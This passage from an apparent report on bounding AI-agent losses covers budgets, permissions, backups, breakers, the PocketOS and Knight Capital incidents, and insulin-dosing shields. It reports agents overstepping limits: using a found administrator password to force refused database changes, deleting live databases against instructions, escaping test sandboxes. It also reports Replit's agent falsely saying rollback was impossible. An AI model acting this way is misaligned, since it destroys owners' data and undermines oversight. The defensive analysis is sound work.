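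Any of the three factors can make a loss large. In February 2026 an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury tried to give a stranger a few dollars and sent more than $250,000, according to AI Productivity's *AI Agent Tried to Send $4, Accidentally Transferred $250K From Its Treasury*. A cap on the largest action would have prevented that. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted ledger value. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000. The same cap would not have helped there, because each call cost only about $3.30. The deletions in Summer Yue's inbox illustrate the third factor, since they continued until she reached her computer.

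### Harms that a budget doesn't bound

The formula needs the largest possible loss per action, which can be far bigger than the amount in the tool call. Suppose a trading agent receives $200 for selling someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50 each, but doesn't own the shares. If the price rises to $150, the agent has to buy them for $15,000 and hand them over for $5,000, so it loses $9,800. The loss grows with the share price and has no limit. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that let language models trade options and found that 13 could reach a loss of this kind. Only three required a person to approve every order in every documented set-up.

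A spending limit can't stop the email that gives one Lee's address to the other, because the email costs nothing to send. The owner can cap how many customer records the assistant may read in an hour, which limits how many people one leak can affect but not what happens to each of them. She also can't take the leak back. Although she can change a leaked password, the customer can't easily change her address. Of the reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of those with a known outcome described irreversible harm.

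Deletion is similar, because a single free call can delete a whole database. For harms like these, the owner has to limit what the agent can reach and make sure she can undo what it does.

### Narrow permissions and separate systems

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term blast radius for everything that one mistake can affect before the agent needs a new authorisation. It points out that the agent's credentials, network routes and tools determine this radius, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them.

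Narrowing an agent's permissions helps only if it removes the operation that does the damage. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models ordinary jobs, such as freeing disk space, in a simulated shop's databases. The jobs had hidden hazards. The agents worked first with each database's default permissions and then with a narrow set drawn mostly from the vendors' advice. The table shows how many of the 432 runs in each cell permanently lost original records.

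| Database | Default rights | Narrow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the narrow rights excluded those commands. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the narrow rights stopped agents from removing tables but still let them delete rows, because ordinary work requires it. Sometimes an agent that couldn't remove a table deleted rows from it instead. The mechanism is clear enough, but small differences in the results table mean little because the runs repeat about a dozen kinds of task.

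Restricting the agent's own account also doesn't stop it from using other people's credentials. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. In the runs with narrow rights, 106 agents found it and 24 of them used it, mostly to make a change that the database had just refused.

Narrow permissions block some legitimate work. Success on simple control tasks fell by up to 9 percentage points where Kaya and colleagues could measure it, and agents could no longer make changes to a table's structure that the user had asked for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an organisation whose overly narrow permissions left its agents working with incomplete information. This is a reason for the shop to let the assistant read the whole order record, including the delivery date, even if it can change only the refund status.

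Test and live systems need separate credentials as well as separate names. In Kaya and colleagues' Valkey set-up, every connection opened in the live database. In 23 runs, an agent trying to empty the test database did not switch to it first and emptied the live one instead. In a scripted part of the study, neither narrow permissions nor a filter on dangerous commands stopped a test clean-up from running against live data, because the same login could edit both. With a login that worked only on the test system, the command would have failed with an error. Separate logins require a second set of accounts and a test system that someone keeps realistic, unlike Yue's small test inbox.

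### Budgets that stop in time

An agent can spend money through its actions and through the computing it uses, and each needs its own limit. The shop's $5,000 budget covers refunds, so it wouldn't stop a loop of model calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run indefinitely and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In all 68 loops, the repeated steps lacked a firm limit.

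Many apparent spending limits don't stop spending. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts only notify the customer, while a separate hard limit makes requests fail. One company head, interviewed by Lichtenberg (2026) for Fortune, found that a weekend of AI coding had cost him $1,000. His card was set to be charged another $1,000 automatically whenever he used up the previous $1,000. Other limits work but act late. On the blog of the software company Waxell, Logan Kelly describes a cloud budget control that checks spending at most three times a day. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in an hour, so at that rate it would spend $400,000 in an eight-hour gap between checks.

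Even a check after every step can come too late to keep an agent within its spending limit. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) set a limit of one cent on two test runs. The runs stopped only when their estimated spending had reached 48 cents and 40 cents, because the control acted after spending had exceeded the limit.

The remedy is to reserve the money first, as the refund gate does when it counts payments still in progress. Nobody knows beforehand what a model call will cost, so the program sets aside the most it could cost and returns the unused part afterwards. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 overruns in real use and tests several ways to prevent them. Agents running in parallel exceeded the cap in all 30 runs when they shared a counter without coordinating, but never when a lock let only one agent use the counter at a time.

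Khan's simplest estimate reserved four to six times what calls actually cost, so it could block calls when most of a $100 budget was still unspent. A nearly exact estimate added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Neither estimate is reliable for models that reason before answering, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. For those models, the hard limit on the provider's side has to be the main cap.

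A budget also has to cover all the agents that draw on the same money. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that could tolerate losses of $250,000 a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order was within the limit, but together the orders exposed the company to 2.4 times the loss it could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, the exposure was 48 times the tolerable loss.

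A shared budget kept all 300 simulated runs within the limit. Each order counted against the budget at 52% of its value, a cautious estimate of what the company would lose after cancelling or reselling, so a $20,000 order used up $10,400. But the budget let through only 14% of the purchases the agents wanted to make during the burst. It can also fail if the estimates are wrong, for instance if one event makes many orders lose value together.

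This evidence comes from simulations and trials. Published incidents mostly involve spending caps that were missing or came too late, perhaps because a working cap produces a failed request, which is unlikely to be reported. Documented rescues of real data have come from another kind of control.

### Delays, backups and rollback

A delay before an action takes effect shortens the period in which an error does damage. If refunds wait d minutes in a queue and the owner needs t minutes to stop the assistant, the bound becomes

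largest action × actions per minute × (t − d),

or zero if d is at least t. With a wait of an hour and the same 30 minutes to notice, the loss falls from $60,000 to nothing, provided that she cancels the queue as well as stopping the assistant. Customers then wait an hour for their money, so she might delay only refunds above $100.

Deletions can work the same way. The database ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes by default, which is long enough for a program that checks immediately but not for an owner who is away longer. Cassandra saves a copy before it empties or removes any table. In Kaya and colleagues' runs with default rights, agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra 62 times, and the copies restored the data every time. The copies take up disk space and don't protect rows that an agent edits or deletes one by one.

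A backup covers those cases too, as long as the agent can't delete it. Of the 392 default-rights runs that ended in permanent loss, 215 lost only a backup copy stored beside the live tables. In most of those runs, the user had asked the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. In the scripted tests, restoring from backups that the agent couldn't reach reversed all 68 permanent losses on four databases. But the researchers made those backups just before each mistake. A shop that backs up every night could lose a day's orders unless it also logs every change. Someone also has to practise the restore, because it may not undo every change. On MySQL, for example, restoring the data left in place an administrator account that the mistake had created.

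In two cases, coding agents deleted live databases, but the data was recovered from copies the agents had no access to. In July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an application that the founder of the software community SaaStr was building, as Kaya and colleagues recount. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. Seven months later, another coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

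An owner who believed the false claim about the rollback might not have tried one. In Kaya and colleagues' study, at least 20% of the runs that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. The owner should therefore compare the data with an earlier copy to find out what to restore.

Restoring the assistant itself from a checkpoint, by contrast, can make it repeat a refund. Wang and colleagues note that a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, or if repeating it has no further effect. The shop can prevent a repeated request from paying twice by giving every refund a fixed reference, such as "order 1187, refund 1", and having the payment tool ignore any reference it has already paid.

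Some actions can be undone, such as placing an order that hasn't shipped. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that designers specify how to undo an action when they grant permission for it. It acknowledges that some actions can't be undone, that saving checkpoints takes a lot of resources, and that undoing one agent's work is difficult once others have built on it. Research on rollback is thin. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

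Files are easier to protect. Zhong and colleagues' file system, for instance, holds changes back until the user approves them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that used it noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. The system barely slowed reading and writing, so the main drawback is the time the user spends reviewing changes at the end.

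### Breakers and isolation

Waiting for a person to step in is the slowest part of stopping an agent, and an automatic breaker removes that wait. It monitors a quantity such as refunds per hour and halts the agent when the number passes a threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers in stages, from slowing down a single agent to pausing all non-essential activity while someone investigates.

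A breaker reacts to losses that have already happened, so it needs loss data quickly. In Mohammadi's simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received this data immediately and at 2.2 times when the data was delayed. For the shop, suppose the breaker trips at $3,000 in an hour but payments take five minutes to appear in its data. At $2,000 a minute, another $10,000 goes out before it acts. A budget that reserves money first is therefore safer for refunds. The breaker is more useful for quantities with no natural budget, such as customer records read or rows deleted. It will also trip on legitimate work, such as refunds for a faulty batch of kettles, and each time someone has to investigate and restart the assistant.

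Stopping one agent may not stop its mistake from spreading. If the assistant has wrongly recorded that Lee received a refund, a bookkeeping agent may already have read this and closed her complaint. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that records what each agent has read, so that it can block only the actions that the bad data reached and let the rest of the work continue. This requires a record of every exchange between agents. A small shop can get part of the benefit by having its agents read the order records instead of each other's summaries, though this takes more lookups.

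An agent's isolation from the outside world also needs checking. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists models from several leading developers that got out of supposedly closed test environments that summer, in some cases through an internet connection left open by mistake.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test system. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS.

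The agent needed a token to do that, a stored key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which nobody had to confirm, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so Crane lost access to those as well. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old.

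When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's account of its own reasons may not be accurate, but its instructions did forbid destructive actions the user hadn't requested.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

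On Sunday, Crane announced that he had his data back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team restored it within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the request had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

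Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Even the narrower tokens might not have helped, because they restrict access by workspace, project or environment, not by type of operation. If Crane needed to manage domains on the live system, a token for that system could presumably still have deleted its volume.

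| Control | Effect on this deletion |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Would have stopped it, if the token had allowed only changes to domains |
| Separate test and live systems | Would have stopped it, if the agent had been unable to read any credential for the live system |
| Spending and rate limits | None, because one free request did all the damage |
| Delayed deletion | Would have reduced it to an interruption until someone pressed undo |
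| Backups out of the agent's reach | Reduced it, by saving the data after a long outage |
| Checkpoint of the agent's own state | None, because the database was outside the checkpoint |
| Holding changes for review | Would have stopped it, if the request had gone through review and the reviewer had refused |
| Automatic breaker | None, because there was no second request to block |
| Isolation between agents | None, because only one agent was involved |

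The restore took about half an hour, but PocketOS's customers were without their records for more than a day. If Railway had rehearsed a recovery procedure and given Crane a named person to call, customers could have had their records back for most of Saturday.

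## Keeping limits in force over months of operation

A gate or a budget protects the shop only while it is switched on and covers what the assistant can do. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty in March, and the owner raises the daily cap per customer from $100 to $500 to clear the complaints. She means to lower it later but forgets. In June the payment company adds a store-credit function to its tool, and the gate doesn't check it because nobody has listed it as a way to pay out money. In September the program that emails her the gate's errors stops working, and she doesn't notice because she had already stopped reading the emails. By then she is running a different system from the one she tested before launch.

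### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, a software update cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its software was conventional code, but like an agent, it chose and sent orders without anyone's approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

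The program at fault, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent it to exchanges as smaller orders. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could then send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

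In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

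At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error in SMARS described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent order after order for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information didn't reach SMARS. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so the same flag now activated it there and made the problem worse.

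In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 of them, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

These trades went into an account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could refuse an order. At the morning's average rate, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have tripped almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a monitoring screen, which raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

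### Why the market access rule didn't prevent it

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. Knight had to comply from July 2011, except with some requirements that the SEC postponed to November. The text then in force, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), required brokers to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and orders that looked like errors or duplicates. The broker had to have direct and exclusive control of these checks, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify annually that they complied with the rule.

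Obeying the rule would probably have prevented most of the loss. If Knight had set a firm-wide threshold of $200 million and linked it to the router, orders would have stopped after about 80 seconds.

But Knight assessed its own compliance mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. The main checks on erroneous orders ran before orders reached SMARS, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or just confirm that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He believed he was certifying that the controls themselves complied, and didn't notice that the statement covered only the processes.

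Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The rule also has no specific requirements for installing software or removing old code. The SEC treated both as part of the general duty to manage risk, but a firm following the rule's list of required controls could easily have overlooked them. More than 14 months after the loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC's press release (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

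### An upkeep procedure

The shop's owner can guard against the same failures with a routine:

1. Name one person for each limit. That person knows why the limit exists, approves changes to it and hands it to a named successor. In a small shop this is the owner, but in a larger company a rule whose author has left may have nobody to defend it when it gets in the way.
2. Give every version of the rules a number, and record what they were tested with. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, identify a deployed agent by its model version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, among other things. A change to any of these can alter what a limit does, even if the rule's wording stays the same. The gate should log the rule version with each decision.
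3. Test before any change, then check every copy afterwards. If eight copies of the gate share the calls at random and one has the old rules, ten test calls will all miss it 26% of the time, because (7/8)¹⁰ = 0.26. The owner has to send a test to each copy by name. She should test the way back to the old version too, since Knight's rollback spread the fault.
4. Store an end date with every exception. The gate would then have returned the $500 cap to $100 in April without anyone having to remember. Among the practices that the US brokerage industry's regulator describes in FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) are returning temporary credit limits to their original values and reviewing the automated controls that do so. The assistant's own memory may need correcting as well, because, as Ding and colleagues warn, an old summary can override fresh evidence. If the assistant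 saved a note that $500 is fine, it may keep proposing refunds that the gate now refuses.
5. Keep the logs where the agent can't edit them. The gate writes them with its own login, and the assistant has no access. An agent told to free up disk space could otherwise delete the only record of what it did.
6. Practise stopping the agent, and time it from the alarm to the last payment. The $60,000 bound on the shop's loss assumed that the owner needs 30 minutes. If a drill takes 50, the bound is $100,000. The drill should end with a check that everything has returned to its normal settings, which Knight's weekend test lacked.
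7. Give someone on duty the authority to stop the agent without asking, and write down when to use it. For the shop, the instruction might be to stop the assistant if refunds run at three times the usual rate for ten minutes, and look for the cause afterwards. At Knight, five minutes of discussion would have cost about $50 million.

The routine takes time, but a shop with three rules can fit much of it on one page. Testing the gate after each change matters most, because the gate can stop working even when every other step has been done correctly.

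### Signs that a gate is decaying

Four measures can reveal a problem before it causes a loss. A change in any of them can have more than one cause, so it is a reason to look at individual calls.

| Measure | If it rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate: share of calls the gate refuses | The agent or its requests have changed, someone is attacking it, or a tool update has made a rule wrong | Calls are bypassing the gate, failed checks are letting calls through, or the agent has improved |
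| Override rate: share of refusals that a person reverses | The rule is too strict, or people are releasing calls without reading them | The rule is more accurate, or staff have found a way around it |
| Delay: time to reach a decision | Lookups are slow or the queue is growing, and timeouts may follow | The system is faster, the gate is skipping a check, or an approver has stopped reading |
| Days since the gate last fired on a planted test | Nobody is running the tests, or the gate is failing them | Someone is testing more often |

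FINRA's report recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. The reasons help show whether overrides come from a bad rule or a careless approver.

The block rate helps spot a gate that has stopped completely. A gate that catches 45 of the assistant's 50 violating calls a year and wrongly blocks 500 permitted ones refuses about 2.2 calls a working day. If refusals occur independently, about one working day in nine has none, but the chance of three such days in a row is only about 1 in 700.

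The refusal count is much worse at revealing a gate that no longer catches violations. If the gate missed all 45 violations but kept making the same false blocks, refusals would fall by only 8%, or about 11 in a quarter. A quarter's count of 136 can easily vary that much by chance. For a rule that hardly ever applies, such as the revocation rule, the count is useless. Anthropic cites refusals in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, as evidence that its classifier is useful there, but a classifier that refused only harmless actions could produce the same figure.

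The owner therefore needs planted tests, in which she sends the gate a forbidden call that can't take effect and checks that it is refused. A failure can last until the next test. With weekly tests, a broken gate could let through up to 1,000 unchecked calls, about one of them a violation. With yearly tests, it could let through up to 50,000, about 50 of them violations.

All four measures miss calls that never reach the gate, such as payments through the new store-credit function. She can find those by comparing the payment company's list of payouts with the gate's list of approved calls. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it.

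### Users who switch off the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was rising about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow, for example, any Python program to run, which is practically the same as allowing everything.

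The growth is better evidence of erosion than the 25%, which is a single measurement and may include sessions in a sandbox where little can go wrong. Users approved 97% of ordinary permission prompts, but most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem willing to object when they care about the decision. Prompting people less often, and about larger decisions, may do more to keep them from switching prompts off than telling them to be careful.

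In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts, and the software ignores allow-rules broad enough to let any code run. Those rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Administrators can set the default mode for a whole organisation. The shop's owner has no administrator above her, so she could make the bypass expire at the end of each session and count how often she uses it.

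### What regulators expect

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way for a person to stop them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, postponed them. A timeline from the privacy organisation FPF (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 for the last main milestones. A shop's refund assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

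US financial regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. Hsu and colleagues report that the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) and referred banks to their broader risk management. FINRA holds that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In December 2025 it suggested only that firms consider how to monitor agents, track their actions, restrict them and keep people in the loop.

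FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A broker that followed this advice couldn't let an agent send refunds. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

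In July 2026, Singapore's central bank and industry partners published a model called SAFR, in which a system checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk thresholds before each action.

### Reliability profiles for agents in finance

None of these measures gives a bank a standard way to show that a particular agent stays within its limits. Hsu, who formerly ran the US agency that supervises national banks, and colleagues propose a document for this purpose called an agent reliability profile. It contains a claim, which a test can disprove, that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls.

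The example profile allows a coding agent to read code, run tests and propose changes, but not to merge or deploy them. A named owner signs the profile, which is valid for one month or until the model, the tools or the controls change materially. Each profile lists the changes that cancel it or require a partial retest. For the shop, that list would include any new function in the payment tool, so the store-credit update in June would have forced a review.

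The evidence has three levels. At the first, the firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without running anything. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, including with prohibited requests, failed tools and situations that require a safe stop. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The overall level is the lowest level reached by any part of the profile, so independent tests of the controls don't make up for an untested claim about autonomy. Failing a critical safety test blocks the profile, even if the agent does well on average.

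A claim that people approve the agent's actions needs evidence from real use, such as how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted errors. If the logs show that approvers accept everything by reflex, the agent has to be classified in the profile as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The catalogue of controls also includes a tested kill switch.

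Knight's 2011 assessment, like the first level, relied on a firm's account of its own controls, which suggests that the first level is weak evidence on its own. The profile's software would at least compare the documents with the actual settings, which might have exposed the $2 million limit that couldn't stop an order. Tests at the second level could have revealed more, provided they covered the eighth server.

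The proposal, a working draft from September 2026, reports no results from real deployments. Hsu and colleagues first want to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They also don't yet know which changes need a full retest, and full retests could be frequent if profiles last only a month. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose testing the platform's shared controls once and letting each agent's profile rely on the result, but a fault in those controls would then undermine every profile at once.

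## Testing limits under changed conditions

A planted test shows whether the gate works today, but not what would happen if the payment company changed its refund tool or customers started writing in another language. To find out, the shop's owner has to make such changes herself, in a copy of the system where no money moves.

### A stress test for the shop

1. Write down what each limit assumes. The table below has one assumption for each of the shop's limits, though a real list would be longer.
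2. Run a set of trial conversations with nothing broken, then run the same set with one assumption broken at a time. The difference between the two is the effect of the break. If a break causes violations in 5% of conversations, 60 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one.
3. Break the assumptions in pairs, then all together. Suppose the gate takes its running total from the payment records. If a customer complains twice, the gate stops the second refund. If the records arrive five minutes late, no harm follows as long as each customer writes once. With both changes, the second request arrives before the first refund is in the records, and the shop pays $40 twice.
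4. Lengthen the run. Repeat the tests over several simulated days, so that the harness has to compact the history and the daily totals have to restart at midnight.
5. For each condition, record the violations, the false blocks and the time from the first violation to the first alarm.

| Limit | Assumption | How to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price | The records and the refund tool both count in cents | Make the tool count in dollars |
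| At most $100 per customer per day | Each customer has one account | Give one customer three accounts |
| Nothing goes out after revocation | The gate receives the flag at once | Delay the flag by five minutes |
| Personal data goes only to approved recipients | Emails resemble the ones used to set the judge's threshold | Have customers write in another language |

Four assumptions give 12 conditions: one with none broken, four with one broken, six with two broken, and one with all four broken. At 60 conversations per condition, the total is 720 conversations.

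The first row shows why time to detection needs its own measurement. If the tool now counts in dollars instead of cents, a refund for a $40 kettle pays out $4,000 without a refusal or an error. If the owner compares payouts with orders only in the evening, she may not notice for eight hours. A $5,000 daily budget at the payment company would stop the second refund of this size but not the first. To catch the change sooner, she could have the tool send one cent to her own account every morning. If a dollar arrives, she knows about the change before any customer asks for a refund.

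### Insulin advisers on new patients

Kwon and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on simulated insulin advisers. They trained policies with eight safe-learning methods, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, using a single patient for each combination of three age groups and three kinds of treatment (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one). Each training run lasted one day. They then tested the policies, without retraining, for seven days on nine other patients per group, who differed in ways the policies couldn't observe, such as how strongly they responded to insulin.

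The table gives the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that rises as glucose moves towards dangerous highs or lows.

| Method | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
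| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The targets were more than 80% of time in range and a risk below 5. The first seven methods met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the new patients. With CPO, the new patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patient did. PCPO did no worse on the new patients, but it had already performed poorly on the training patient.

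The simulator already had fixed gates. It blocked insulin when glucose was below 70, blocked a second dose within an hour, and allowed at most eight doses a day. Such rules can stop a dose that would be wrong for anyone, but they don't account for how strongly a particular patient responds.

The test changed both the patients and the length of the run. It is unclear from the comparison whether the training patient's scores also come from seven-day runs. If they come from one-day runs, part of the drop may be due to the longer runs.

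### How much a shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added their predictive shield, which checks doses against a glucose forecast. The table shows the percentage-point changes in time in range, followed by those in glucose variability (standard deviation divided by mean), for four of the methods. A fall in variability is good.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
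| CPO | +4.7 / −2.6 | +13.5 / −6.7 | +5.2 / −2.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 / −3.2 | +14.2 / −5.5 | +4.5 / +4.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 / −1.2 | +8.0 / 0.0 | +11.8 / −7.3 |
| RCPO | +6.9 / −3.9 | +12.7 / −0.8 | +0.9 / +5.0 |

With the shield, CPO reached 95% time in range for type 2 patients with a pump, higher than its score on the training patients. But the 14-point gains all come from that group. For type 1 patients, the gain averaged 4.5 points across the eight methods.

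Without a pump, three methods increased time in range but also made glucose more variable. Under PPO-Lagrangian, the coefficient of variation rose from about 29% to 33%, which at a mean glucose of 140 mg/dL is a standard deviation of 47 instead of 41. Large swings carry their own risks, so time in range alone would have overstated the improvement.

A simpler shield with fixed thresholds for glucose and active insulin often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with a large dose that pushed glucose too low, then recommended food, which raised it again. The fixed rules did better than the predictive shield in some cases when the policy was very poor, as with PCPO. The predictive shield only adjusts the probabilities that the policy gives to each dose, so it helps little when the policy gives bad doses high probabilities.

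### What the shield guarantees

The proof behind the predictive shield assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the period it covers. If the shield allows only doses whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, each allowed dose keeps real glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α. With a shield threshold of 80, ε is 10, so if the forecast low is 82 and is at most 10 too high, the real low is at least 72.

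For a patient who responds unusually strongly to insulin, the same forecast might be 15 mg/dL too high, and glucose would fall to 67. Over two hours, the forecasts were wrong by 2.8 mg/dL on average, but a small average error doesn't rule out occasional errors above 10. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts invalid, and they haven't tested the shield on real patients.

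The guarantee also covers only one forecast period at a time. If α is 1% and each period lasts two hours, a week contains 84 periods. If the periods are independent, the chance that all of them go well could be as low as 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%. And the proof doesn't apply to doses that the shield penalises but the policy picks anyway, or to readings between 60 and 80, where the shield makes no forecasts.

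### Shields that adapt to hidden changes

The diabetes shield can handle new patients because its forecasts adapt to them. It holds several learned patterns of glucose response and weights them to fit the patient's own recent readings. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues had used the same idea for simulated robots whose friction or mass might change from run to run. The shield predicts

next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a),

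where s is the current state and a the proposed action. Training fixes the functions g. As the robot moves, the shield refits the weights b to its latest movements by least squares, which is quick because there are only k of them. The policy receives the weights too, so it can change its behaviour without retraining.

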